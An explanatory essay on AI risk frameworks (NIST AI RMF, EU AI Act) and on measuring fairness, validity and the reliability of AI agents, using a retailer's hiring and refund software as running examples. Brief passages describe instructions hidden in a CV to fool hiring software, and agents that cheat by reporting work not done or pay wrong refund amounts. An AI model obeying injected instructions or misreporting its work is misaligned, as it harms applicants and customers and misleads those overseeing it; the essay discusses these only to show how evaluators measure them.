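The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 gave NIST a more openly political task. In a notice above its *Executive Summary* of the framework, NIST describes the task as revising the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST said on its website in August 2026 that it was working on a revised version, but none had appeared by early December. Some vendors' web pages announce a "version 2.0", but they are unreliable. NIST has kept building on the 2023 text, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

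The effect of the instruction is hard to predict, because the 2023 framework never uses the word "misinformation" or the word "climate" in its running text. The instruction could affect the following passages:

| Subject | What the 2023 framework asks for | What removal would change |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Diverse teams should inform decisions about risk | Who draws up the list |
| Fairness and bias | Organisations should evaluate both and document the results | What assessors test |
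| Environment | Organisations should assess the impact of training and managing models | What assessors test |

On a narrow reading, NIST would delete the passages on diversity, equity and inclusion but leave every test in place, so the retailer would still compare how the software treats older and younger applicants. On a broad reading, NIST would also delete the passages on fairness, as part of diversity, and on environmental impact, as part of climate change. An assessor who followed the new text would then have no prompt to look at either.

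The narrow reading could matter too. NIST argues in the framework that diverse teams expose hidden assumptions and notice more problems. This is plausible, because someone who uses a screen reader is more likely to notice that the application form doesn't work with one. But the framework cites no study for the claim, and it counts differences in discipline and experience as diversity, as well as demographic differences. A revised version could keep some of these kinds of diversity and drop others.

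NIST's generative AI profile covers misinformation under information integrity and has a separate heading for environmental impacts. The instruction, as NIST summarises it, names only the framework. If NIST revised the framework and left the profile unchanged, it would have removed nothing about misinformation.

The Action Plan presents the change as a defence of free speech. Its supporters worry that an official list that treats misinformation as a harm will encourage companies to suppress lawful opinions. Critics worry that people will act on false medical advice. Measuring how often a chatbot gets its facts wrong cannot settle this disagreement.

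### The hiring software under American and European lists

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Annex III classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The legislature has therefore already decided whom the list of risks must protect and that hiring needs special attention. The American framework mentions hiring only as an example of a profile that somebody could write.

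| Possible harm | AI Risk Management Framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The software ranks older applicants below equally good younger ones | Evaluate fairness and bias | Examine the data for bias and assess the risk of discrimination |
| Applicants' records leak | Evaluate privacy and security | Assess the risk to privacy and test security |
| An applicant hides instructions to the model in a CV | Evaluate security | Test security |
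| A rejected applicant can't find out why | Examine transparency and interpret the output | Give the employer usable information; the applicant may have a right to an explanation |
| The software picks people who soon leave | Evaluate validity; the employer's loss is a harm | Test accuracy; the employer's loss is not a listed concern |
| Training the model uses a lot of electricity | Assess environmental impact | Voluntary codes of conduct for the hiring software; the maker of a general-purpose model must generally document its energy use |
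| The software infers applicants' emotions from video | No specific entry | Banned, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons |

The two lists overlap a great deal. An assessor who worked conscientiously through either one would test for discrimination, privacy and security, and might run many of the same tests. (How to turn fairness into a number is a separate difficulty, and both lists leave much of it open.)

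The NIST framework and the EU Act differ more in who can drop risks from the list. NIST lets organisations select among the framework's categories, so a retailer could decide that fairness testing isn't worth the money. American employment law would still forbid discrimination, and the framework tells organisations to follow the law, but the retailer might first learn of a problem from a lawsuit. A provider under the EU Act can't drop discrimination from its assessment, because the Act treats it as a risk to a fundamental right.

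The European list is also incomplete. The provider of the hiring software doesn't have to assess its environmental impact, although the maker of a general-purpose language model inside it generally has to document that model's known or estimated energy consumption. The Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. The term "fundamental rights" is so broad that an assessor would have to decide whether marking down applicants who live far away threatens any right, and how seriously.

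NIST's national-security work would lead to a different set of tests. If the supplier had built the hiring software on a Chinese model, an assessor might look for hidden vulnerabilities or foreign influence. The software could pass all of these tests and still unfairly reject older applicants.

### Political goals and evidence

Critics of these lists can object that politics decides what counts as a risk. The 2025 instruction supports this objection, since NIST's summary of it cites no finding that misinformation or environmental damage has become less harmful. If NIST interprets the instruction broadly, the same hiring software could be flagged under the 2023 framework but not under the next one. A buyer told that a supplier "follows the NIST framework" would have to ask which version, and many buyers wouldn't know to do so.

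Defenders can reply that every list needs such goals. In the 2023 version, NIST names human centricity, social responsibility and sustainability as core concepts of responsible AI. These are values too, even though more than 240 organisations helped write the document. Without such goals, nobody could explain why the list should include a wrongful rejection but not an unattractive font on the application form. On this view, governments may change the goals, and standards bodies should state them so that readers know what a list is for.

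A list of AI risks needs goals, but that doesn't justify every change to the list. Once NIST has stated a goal, people who disagree about politics can still check whether the list serves it. If the revised framework kept its concern for harm to individuals and groups but dropped the evaluation of fairness, the list would fail to serve the framework's own goal. If NIST announced instead that the framework now protected only national security and business, critics could attack the goal, but the omission would be consistent with it. In both cases, whether a piece of software rejects more older applicants than it should remains partly a question of evidence, though politics can affect whether anyone is required to check.

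Stating a goal helps only if the goal is specific enough to rule something out. A goal such as "quality of life" could justify testing the hiring software for bias, for electricity use or for neither. A more useful statement would follow NIST's advice to document what an organisation does not measure. The retailer could write that it wants to protect applicants from unfair rejection, that it tested for differences by age, sex and disability, and that it did not test the effect of where people live. An applicant from a distant suburb could then challenge the omission.

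## How a quality such as fairness becomes a measurement

Nobody can directly measure how fair hiring software is. An assessor can observe that the software rejected 300 of 500 older applicants, but needs an argument to draw a conclusion about fairness from that figure, and the argument can be wrong even if the count is right. Social scientists have long had the same problem with intelligence, democracy and social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods for measuring such concepts to AI.

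### From a construct to a number

A construct is a quality that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe. To operationalise a construct is to define it by a procedure that yields an observation or a number. One of Jacobs and Wallach's examples is software that American health systems use to choose patients for programmes of extra care. There are five steps from the construct to the decision:

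1. The construct is how much a patient would benefit from the programme.
2. The definition is that patients with the greatest care needs benefit most.
3. The procedure is to predict each patient's future care costs from past costs.
4. The number is the predicted cost.
5. The interpretation is that a patient with a high predicted cost has great needs and should get a place.

The third step went wrong because it treated cost as a measure of need. People with poor access to care cost less, however ill they are. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach discuss, found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy. The software may have predicted costs very well, and checking its predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the problem.

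Measurement errors can be random or systematic. If someone measures a person's height many times with a good ruler, the small errors average out. On dating websites, men exaggerate their height more often than women and by more, so averaging a million profiles would still give a wrong comparison between men's and women's heights. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links random error to repeatability and systematic error to validity. A measurement is repeatable if it gives the same result when someone does it again. A New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that much in a year, so the measure was probably at fault.

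The AI system itself may also vary between tests. A language model can give different answers to the same question, which changes the test result even if the assessor does everything correctly. Raza and colleagues therefore distinguish the repeatability of a measurement from the reliability of the system, which they assess under robustness.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a social-science measurement problem, and that developers often skip the second step, defining the concept. Their example is measuring how much text a chatbot produces that demeans social groups. Someone first has to choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and disabled people, and then decide what counts as demeaning, perhaps comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. Both choices should come before writing instructions for the people who will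 count these patterns and adding up the counts.

Separating the definition from the procedure lets more people take part. A disabled person who can't program might object that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". An engineer can find a different sort of mistake, such as a bug that drops one pattern from the total. Without a clear definition, the people doing the labelling have to decide what counts. Wallach and colleagues say this happened with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping. Paid online workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group was a stereotype.

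### Kinds of validity

No single check can establish that a measurement is valid. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of validity, each of which is a matter of degree. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) groups them differently and adds external validity.

| Kind of validity | What the assessor asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look reasonable? | A colleague notices that a count of demeaning text ignores common slurs |
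| Content | Does it cover the whole construct and nothing else? | A score for the risk of reoffending counts new arrests, so it misses crimes without an arrest and includes false arrests |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same quality? | Human readers and a trained classifier should find similar amounts of demeaning text |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other qualities? | The count of demeaning text should not simply follow how negative the text is |
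| Predictive | Does it predict related facts outside the test? | Patients with equal predicted costs should have been equally healthy, and were not |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what people already know? | If demeaning text often causes complaints, outputs with high counts should attract more of them |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | A model that does well on multiple-choice science questions may do worse when it has to write the answer |
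| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | Schools that judged teachers by pupils' test scores encouraged them to teach to the test |

How much evidence an assessor needs depends on the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish criteria, which people can measure directly, from constructs, which they can't. Suppose a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is fairly good evidence that it can solve textbook problems in linear algebra, which is a criterion. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons like a human expert, which is a construct, because reasoning covers much more than competition problems. *Validating Claims About AI*, Stanford HAI's version of the argument for policymakers, starts by identifying the exact claim.

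This approach also rescues some imperfect tests. A score that reliably predicts what a buyer cares about is useful even if nobody agrees which construct it measures. The buyer has to check the prediction, though. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) gives the case of someone who chooses a language model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. They should first find out whether models with higher scores really are better at tax forms. (A nomological network is a map of how constructs relate to each other and to things people can observe.)

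Many AI tests come without such checks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, called for better practice and reporting on validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that two tests of the same quality should rank the models similarly, and tests of different qualities should agree less.

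Bias tests often disagreed with one another. One of them, BBQ, includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that is bad at reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests, with an average correlation 0.15 higher. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model, and a company could improve it by making the model better at reasoning without making it any less biased.

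The bias tests may still be sound even though they disagree, because "bias" may cover several separate things, and a model could do well on one and badly on another. The study also found a case where tests worked as intended. Researchers created tests of over-refusal, a model's tendency to reject harmless requests, because tests of refusing harmful requests could not detect it. As expected, models that did better on one kind of test tended to do worse on the other.

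### Accuracy, robustness, fairness and explainability

Suppose the retailer's hiring software predicts which applicants would leave within six months, and the retailer plans to reject anyone the software flags. To test it, the retailer hires 2,000 applicants regardless of the prediction and waits six months. The results are as follows.

| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Left, and the software had flagged them | 400 | 160 |
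| Left, and it had not | 100 | 40 |
| Stayed, but it had flagged them | 100 | 40 |
| Stayed, and it had not | 400 | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of predictions that were right, here 1,720 of 2,000, or 86%. It gives equal weight to rejecting a dependable applicant and hiring someone who soon leaves, although the two mistakes hurt different people. Calculating it also requires the unusual trial, because in normal use the retailer would never learn whether the people it rejected would have stayed, and so could not fill in the first and third rows. Leaving early is also only a proxy for being a bad recruit, since someone may leave because the warehouse cut their hours.

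Raza and colleagues define robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances. A tester could take the same 2,000 applications, change things that shouldn't matter, such as the layout of each CV, and run the software again. If accuracy fell from 86% to 80%, the drop of six percentage points would be one measure of robustness. It would apply only to the changes the tester tried, and other changes, such as a recession that made everybody reluctant to leave a job, could affect the software far more.

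Robustness against attack is harder to compare between products. Suppose an instruction hidden in a CV fools the software in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries once per CV will report a success rate of about 2%. A tester who tries ten times per CV, and counts the CV if any attempt works, will report about 18% for the same software, assuming the attempts succeed independently. Using the same procedure for every product would remove this discrepancy, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. For example, attacks written to defeat one supplier's software may miss the weaknesses of another's.

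To measure fairness, assessors usually compare a statistic between groups. In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, De Santis and Esposito point out that the EU AI Act sets no fixed list of metrics and no numerical thresholds, and suggest metrics for each of the Act's requirements. For fairness these include demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, and equalised odds, which requires equal error rates. The retailer's software would let through 50% of applicants under 30 and 80% of the others, so it fails demographic parity. It also fails equalised odds, because it wrongly flags 20% of the younger people who stayed and 5% of the older ones.

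These calculations need data on each person's group, which the retailer may not have. Jacobs and Wallach warn against guessing race or gender from other information, because the guesses can themselves cause harm. A group average can also hide unfair treatment of individuals within the group. Fairness scores can sometimes be misleading, too. One part of the DecodingTrust test suite has a model predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as race, gender, age and education. A model that reflects real inequality more accurately may predict bigger differences between groups, and so get a worse fairness score. Predicting those differences might be a serious fault in software that sets wages, but is not obviously a fault if the software is used to study wages.

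Explainability has the weakest measures of the four. De Santis and Esposito suggest the percentage of outputs that are interpretable, the completeness of the model's documentation, and the coverage of SHAP and LIME, two methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a result. These are easy to count once someone has defined "interpretable". But a tool that attaches a reason to 98% of rejections would have 98% coverage even if every reason were wrong or no applicant could understand them. To check the reasons, an assessor would have to change the inputs they cite, see whether the decision changes, and ask applicants what they understood.

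In March 2026, NIST ranked explainability, interpretability and the design of human-AI interaction for decisions among the topics least ready for standards. It ranked transparency between AI actors, such as a developer and its customer, among the most ready, along with security and privacy. A standard can therefore list the documents a supplier must hand over, even though nobody yet has a good way to score an explanation.

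The retailer's trial suggests why testing datasets rank below testing metrics. The formula for accuracy is simple, but suitable data may be much harder to get. The ranking doesn't name fairness, though measures of fairness presumably belong with the other testing metrics. Their formulas are ready in the sense that anyone can calculate them, but the measures conflict with one another.

### Why fairness measures conflict

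By two measures, the retailer's software treats both age groups equally. In each group, 80% of the people it flags leave (its precision, or positive predictive value), and it flags 80% of the people who leave (its true-positive rate). But an applicant under 30 who would stay is four times as likely as an older one to be wrongly flagged and lose the job.

The cause is that half of the younger group leaves and only a fifth of the older one. Call this share the prevalence, $p$, and let $N$ be the number of people in the group. Then $pN$ people leave, and the software correctly flags $TPR \times pN$ of them. The precision, $PPV$, determines how many wrong flags come with each correct one, namely $(1-PPV)/PPV$, which here is one for every four. Dividing the wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ people who stay gives the false-positive rate:

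$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

$$\text{under 30: } \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 0.8 = 20\% \qquad \text{30 and over: } \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 0.8 = 5\%$$

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to show that precision and error rates cannot all be equal between groups when prevalence differs, except in trivial cases such as software that never flags anyone wrongly. If the retailer requires an equal false-positive rate, the groups will therefore differ in precision, the false-negative rate or both. In the table, the figure for applicants under 30 comes first.

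| What the retailer makes equal | Precision | Leavers flagged | Stayers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and leavers flagged | 80% and 80% | 80% and 80% | 20% and 5% |
| Both error rates | 80% and 50% | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% |
| Precision and stayers wrongly flagged | 80% and 80% | 20% and 80% | 5% and 5% |

In the second row, the software achieves equality by wrongly flagging 120 more older applicants, which helps nobody under 30. In the third row, it misses most of the younger people who will leave, so the retailer bears the cost. The formula doesn't determine which of these is fairest. This software could not meet a standard that demanded both equal precision and equal error rates, so a standards committee has to choose between them.

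Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally precise for both groups. Both statements were largely correct. In the data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Even if precision and true-positive rates were equal, that difference would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants, which raises the ratio further.

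*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a label. It considered three conditions for fairness. The scores should be calibrated, so that among people with a score of 70%, about 70% in each group reoffend. People who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or prediction is perfect. The proof applies to any method of scoring, so a judge who estimated the risks personally would face the same conflict.

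The conflict depends on what the data measure. COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the gap between 51% and 39% partly reflects policing, and a tool that predicts arrests with equal precision across groups may not predict crimes with equal precision. An assessor should therefore check content validity before deciding which fairness measure to give up.

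Small differences in prevalence also cause only small conflicts. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) shows that, with a small margin of error, many models can satisfy several fairness measures at once, even when prevalence differs moderately between groups. If 50% of the younger applicants and 45% of the older ones left, the retailer's false-positive rates would be 20% and about 16%, a difference within a five-point margin. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem also has an approximate version, in which nearly equal treatment requires nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction. The two results are compatible, and in practice whether a model can satisfy several measures depends largely on the margin the standard allows.

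Prevalence may also change when people respond to the software. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds that the measures can sometimes be reconciled in that case. But if one group generally finds it harder to comply, achieving both equal precision and equal error rates requires different stakes for the two groups. The retailer might, for instance, have to pay younger recruits a larger bonus for staying, which older recruits could reasonably call unfair.

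Adding more fairness measures doesn't settle the matter either. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove that software can pass any finite list of fairness tests and still fail another one, as long as the two groups' data differ in some way. Their standard of fairness allows no difference to remain. A sensible standard could be much less strict, since few people would call the hiring software unfair merely because older applicants have longer CVs. They also show that the largest difference that could remain shrinks as assessors add well-chosen tests. Their more practical warning is that when prevalence differs between the groups, a score that fully satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds carries no information about the outcome. De Santis and Esposito list both among their example metrics for the AI Act, but an assessor who required software to meet both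 exactly would make it useless for prediction.

### Can anyone measure a contested quality?

Critics can go further and say that fairness has no correct measure. Jacobs and Wallach call it an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Some think fairness means treating similar individuals alike, while others think it means treating groups alike. People can also disagree about who counts as similar, since two applicants with the same qualifications may have had very different opportunities to get them. Some also think fairness requires making up for past injustice, which comparing error rates cannot measure.

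On this view, ProPublica and Northpointe were really arguing about values, not mathematics. Northpointe wanted a high-risk label to mean the same for every defendant, and ProPublica wanted innocent people to face the same risk of a mistake. Jacobs and Wallach object that putting this disagreement in mathematical terms hides it from the defendants, who have the most to lose.

To measure a construct, Jacobs and Wallach consider it enough to state which understanding of it one is using, though some social scientists insist that everyone must first agree on a single understanding. Their example of height shows why this is reasonable. The designer of a kitchen worktop may need a person's standing height, or sitting height if the person uses a wheelchair. Neither is the one correct height, but a designer who knows what the worktop is for can choose between them and measure accurately. Similarly,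 the retailer can measure how often it would wrongly reject dependable applicants of different ages, even if philosophers never agree about fairness.

This reply is convincing about measurement, but it leaves much power with whoever picks the definition. Mehrotra and colleagues make the same point about trustworthiness. The supplier of the hiring software could calculate ten fairness measures, find that precision is equal and false-positive rates are not, and then define "fair" as equal precision. Its definition would be clear and its figures correct. A standard could prevent this by fixing the measure, the groups and the margin before anyone runs the test. It could also require the supplier to report "equal precision for applicants under and over 30" instead of "fair", so readers know what the result covers.

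Some parts of fairness can be assessed without a number. On many accounts, a fair process lets a rejected applicant appeal to someone who has the authority to change the decision. An assessor can check this by reading the appeals procedure, submitting a few appeals and seeing whether anyone answers.

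## What test results show about a system in use

In the retailer's trial, the hiring software was right about 86% of 2,000 applicants. This is good evidence of how it will do on next year's applicants only if several things are true. The trial must have included enough people, and they must resemble next year's applicants. The software must not have learned from the trial applicants' records beforehand. Conditions in the warehouse and the job market must stay roughly the same, and the software must work in normal use as it did in the trial. A bigger trial would help only with the number of people.

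The inference is harder for AI agents, which can do more kinds of things and so fail in more ways. Suppose the retailer also wants an agent to answer customers' messages and pay refunds.

### How many trials a claim needs

The retailer might accept an agent that pays the wrong person less than once in 10,000 requests. It tests the agent on $n$ requests and sees no such mistake. If the true failure rate were $p$ and the trials were independent, the chance of a clean run would be $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the retailer needs that chance to be 5% or less:

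$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To support a claim that the agent's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the retailer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A test of 1,000 requests without a failure only supports a claim that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If the agent makes one mistake during the test, the retailer needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the original claim.

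Runs that repeat the same request may not be independent trials. Suppose the agent fails every time on one request in a thousand and never on the rest, which is ten times the failure rate the retailer will accept. If an evaluator runs 300 random requests 100 times each, there is a 74% chance that the set includes none of the requests that cause failures, and the agent would then complete all 30,000 runs without a mistake.

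Checking the results of 30,000 trials by hand, at two minutes each, would take 1,000 hours, so evaluators often have software grade the answers, usually another language model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of institutes in nine countries and the EU. Its guidance, *Best Practice*, warns that automatic grading favours qualities a machine can easily score. For example, software can easily check whether a refund reached the right account, but it may be poor at assessing whether a bereaved customer got a considerate reply. *Best Practice* recommends checking the automatic grades against human judgement on a representative sample.

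### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Evaluators usually report one figure for a benchmark, the share of correct answers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), a report for NIST numbered AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that this figure could estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included. Buyers mostly want to know generalised accuracy, because they rarely care about the particular questions.

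The two have different margins of error. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly, and suppose the evaluator asks each of $n$ questions $k$ times. If the questions are a random sample, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{benchmark: } \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{nk} \qquad\qquad \text{generalised: } \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{nk}$$

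where the bar means an average over questions. The term with $nk$ comes from the model's inconsistency on the same question, and asking again reduces it. The term with $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ comes from differences between questions, and only more questions reduce it.

Take two imaginary models that both score 80% on 200 questions. The table gives 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| Model | Quantity | Each question asked once | Each question asked ten times |
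|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 160 questions, always wrong on 40 | Benchmark accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| | Generalised accuracy | ±5.5 | ±5.5 |
| Right 80% of the time on every question | Benchmark accuracy | ±5.5 | ±1.8 |
| | Generalised accuracy | ±5.5 | ±1.8 |

An evaluator who asks each question only once can't tell these models apart. The usual formula would give both a margin of 5.5 points, which is far too wide for the benchmark accuracy of the model that never varies.

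Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (various reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In that case, one model did better on the benchmark's questions, but a buyer has no good evidence that it would do better on others.

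The report recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version gives each AI model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a single distribution:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_j - b_i$$

An AI model with an ability of 1.4 would answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 80% of the time, and a question of difficulty 1.4 half the time. In NIST's tests, statistical mixed models gave about the same estimates of generalised accuracy as plain averages, with narrower margins of error. The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions about the data, and an evaluator who gets these wrong could report a margin that is too narrow. The method provides some ways to check the assumptions.

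Mixed models also show patterns that an average hides. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 language models. A question's difficulty for the models had little to do with the difficulty label its writer had given it. Perhaps different questions are hard for people and for language models, or the labels are wrong even for people.

A group of the models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the argument task, their answers to the same question varied more. A company could perhaps find out which kinds of table cause trouble and have a person read those. This would be harder with arguments, because a model may judge the same argument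 correctly once and incorrectly the next time.

### Success on every try

Two systems with 90% accuracy can differ in how consistently they succeed at the same task. If one system's errors fall at random, it gets eight independent tries in a row right only 43% of the time ($0.9^8 = 0.43$). If the other always succeeds on the same 90% of tasks, it gets all eight tries right on 90% of all tasks.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of the reliability of AI agents by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and introduced faults such as timeouts. They used twelve measures to assess four parts of reliability, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other industries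 where failures can kill.

| Part of reliability | What the study examined | Possible failure of the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow the same steps and use similar resources | It grants a refund on one run and refuses the same request on the next |
| Robustness | How the agent copes with faults, changed data and new wording | It understands "I'd like a refund" but not "send my money back" |
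| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | It reports 95% confidence in decisions that are wrong half the time |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set limits, and how much harm results | It pays out $5,000 instead of $50 |

Between early 2024 and late 2025, new models became steadily more accurate, but their overall consistency, robustness and predictability improved only marginally. Agents often handled real technical faults well but failed when someone rephrased a request. Most could not distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would get wrong, so the retailer couldn't count on such an agent to pass difficult cases to staff.

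Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to check full transcripts from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, for broken rules. The most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount. They point out that final accuracy scores would not have revealed this. They also found grading errors in τ-bench, so some apparent unreliability comes from the test itself. A confident, correct agent could look overconfident because the answer key was wrong, and predictability scores improved for almost all agents on a subset of tasks with the known errors removed.

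The researchers call these findings preliminary, and their study used a limited set of benchmarks. Models have also improved since late 2025. But *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), published in November, points out that leading models can still fail at tasks people consider simple. It also notes that few benchmarks measure whether these models succeed on repeated runs or on close variants of a question, and it introduces a benchmark of elementary tasks that measures both.

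A model's score depends heavily on the scoring rule. Some evaluations give a model credit if it solves a hard task at least once in several attempts, while this benchmark requires it to succeed every time. If a model has a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, but only a 0.4% chance of succeeding on all eight. The first figure is useful for learning what a model can do at its best, but the retailer needs something closer to the second because a customer usually asks for a refund once.

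How much consistency a buyer needs from an AI agent depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help a person but not to act alone. An inconsistent agent mostly wastes time if an employee reads every refund it proposes, but if it pays refunds itself, customers with identical complaints will get different answers.

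### Unrepresentative and leaked test items

Statistical margins are also valid only if the test items resemble a random sample of the tasks the system handles in use. Suppose 70% of the requests in the retailer's test ask where a parcel is and 30% dispute a charge, while real customers send equal numbers of each. If the agent gets 98% of the parcel questions and 80% of the disputes right, it will score about 93% in the test and 89% in use. An evaluator who knows the real mix can correct for this, but not for kinds of request that the test leaves out, such as messages from people trying to trick the agent.

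The eight recommendations in *Measuring what Matters* cover several of these problems. The paper advises people who build benchmarks to make the dataset represent the task, acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse, use statistical methods to compare models, and analyse the errors. An error analysis would quickly show the retailer that most of the errors involve disputed charges.

*Measuring what Matters* also advises preparing for contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data. The model may then score well because it has seen the answers, and do worse on new questions. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk. In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which runs models on data their developers have never seen. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), data providers supply a dataset and a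 task and learn how leading models perform, while model providers learn how their models compare with others.

NIST's AITE programme began with three tests and results from one model. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the first tasks as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases to hundreds of tests, and to publish scores with measures of uncertainty. But even test data that a model has not seen before may not suit a particular buyer's needs. NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, but suggest that some generalisation may become possible once there are many more tests.

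A hospital could get around this by submitting its own scans to see how several models do on them, but AITE will accept very few new tests in its first phase. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key for mistakes.

The choice of test items matters even more for rare or hidden behaviour. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an agent cheats, for example by reporting work it has not done. The evaluator runs the agent 40 times in each of 25 scenarios, or 1,000 times in total, and catches it cheating in 0.8% of runs. That rate describes the 25 scenarios the evaluator chose, and the agent may cheat more or less often on the retailer's refunds.

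This doesn't follow, because the eight runs with cheating might come from eight different scenarios, or all from one in which the agent cheats a fifth of the time. If paying refunds resembles that one scenario, the retailer should expect a rate closer to 20%. If it resembles none of the 25, the retailer can infer little from the results, however many times the evaluator repeats the scenarios. Even if an agent never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios, the retailer could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 11% of all such scenarios would lead it to cheat. Evaluators also presumably choose scenarios that make cheating tempting, so the measured rates may be higher than those in everyday work.

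A comparison between agents probably carries over to other scenarios better than each agent's rate does. If one agent cheated in 1% of runs and another in 60%, the gap would probably stay large after the evaluator changed some scenarios, but a different set of scenarios might well reverse the order of two agents that cheated in 4% and 8% of runs.

### Changed conditions and altered behaviour

Small changes in how an evaluator asks a question can alter the result. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 easy science questions in 32 configurations, which varied the wording, the order of the answer options and the number of worked examples in the prompt. For every model, a single configuration was a poor guide to which questions were hard for the model, with a reliability of at most 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average of all 32 configurations reached at least 0.85 for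 every model that did better than guessing. A result from only one prompt may therefore partly reflect that prompt, and the retailer's supplier will probably use a different prompt.

A system's effect in use also depends on the people using it. A stroke detector might be very accurate in a test and make no difference in a hospital where doctors ignore its alerts. Uplift studies address this by measuring whether people do a task better with an AI system than with what they would otherwise use, such as an internet search. In November 2026 NIST released a draft on how to evaluate uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), and is accepting comments until 22 February.

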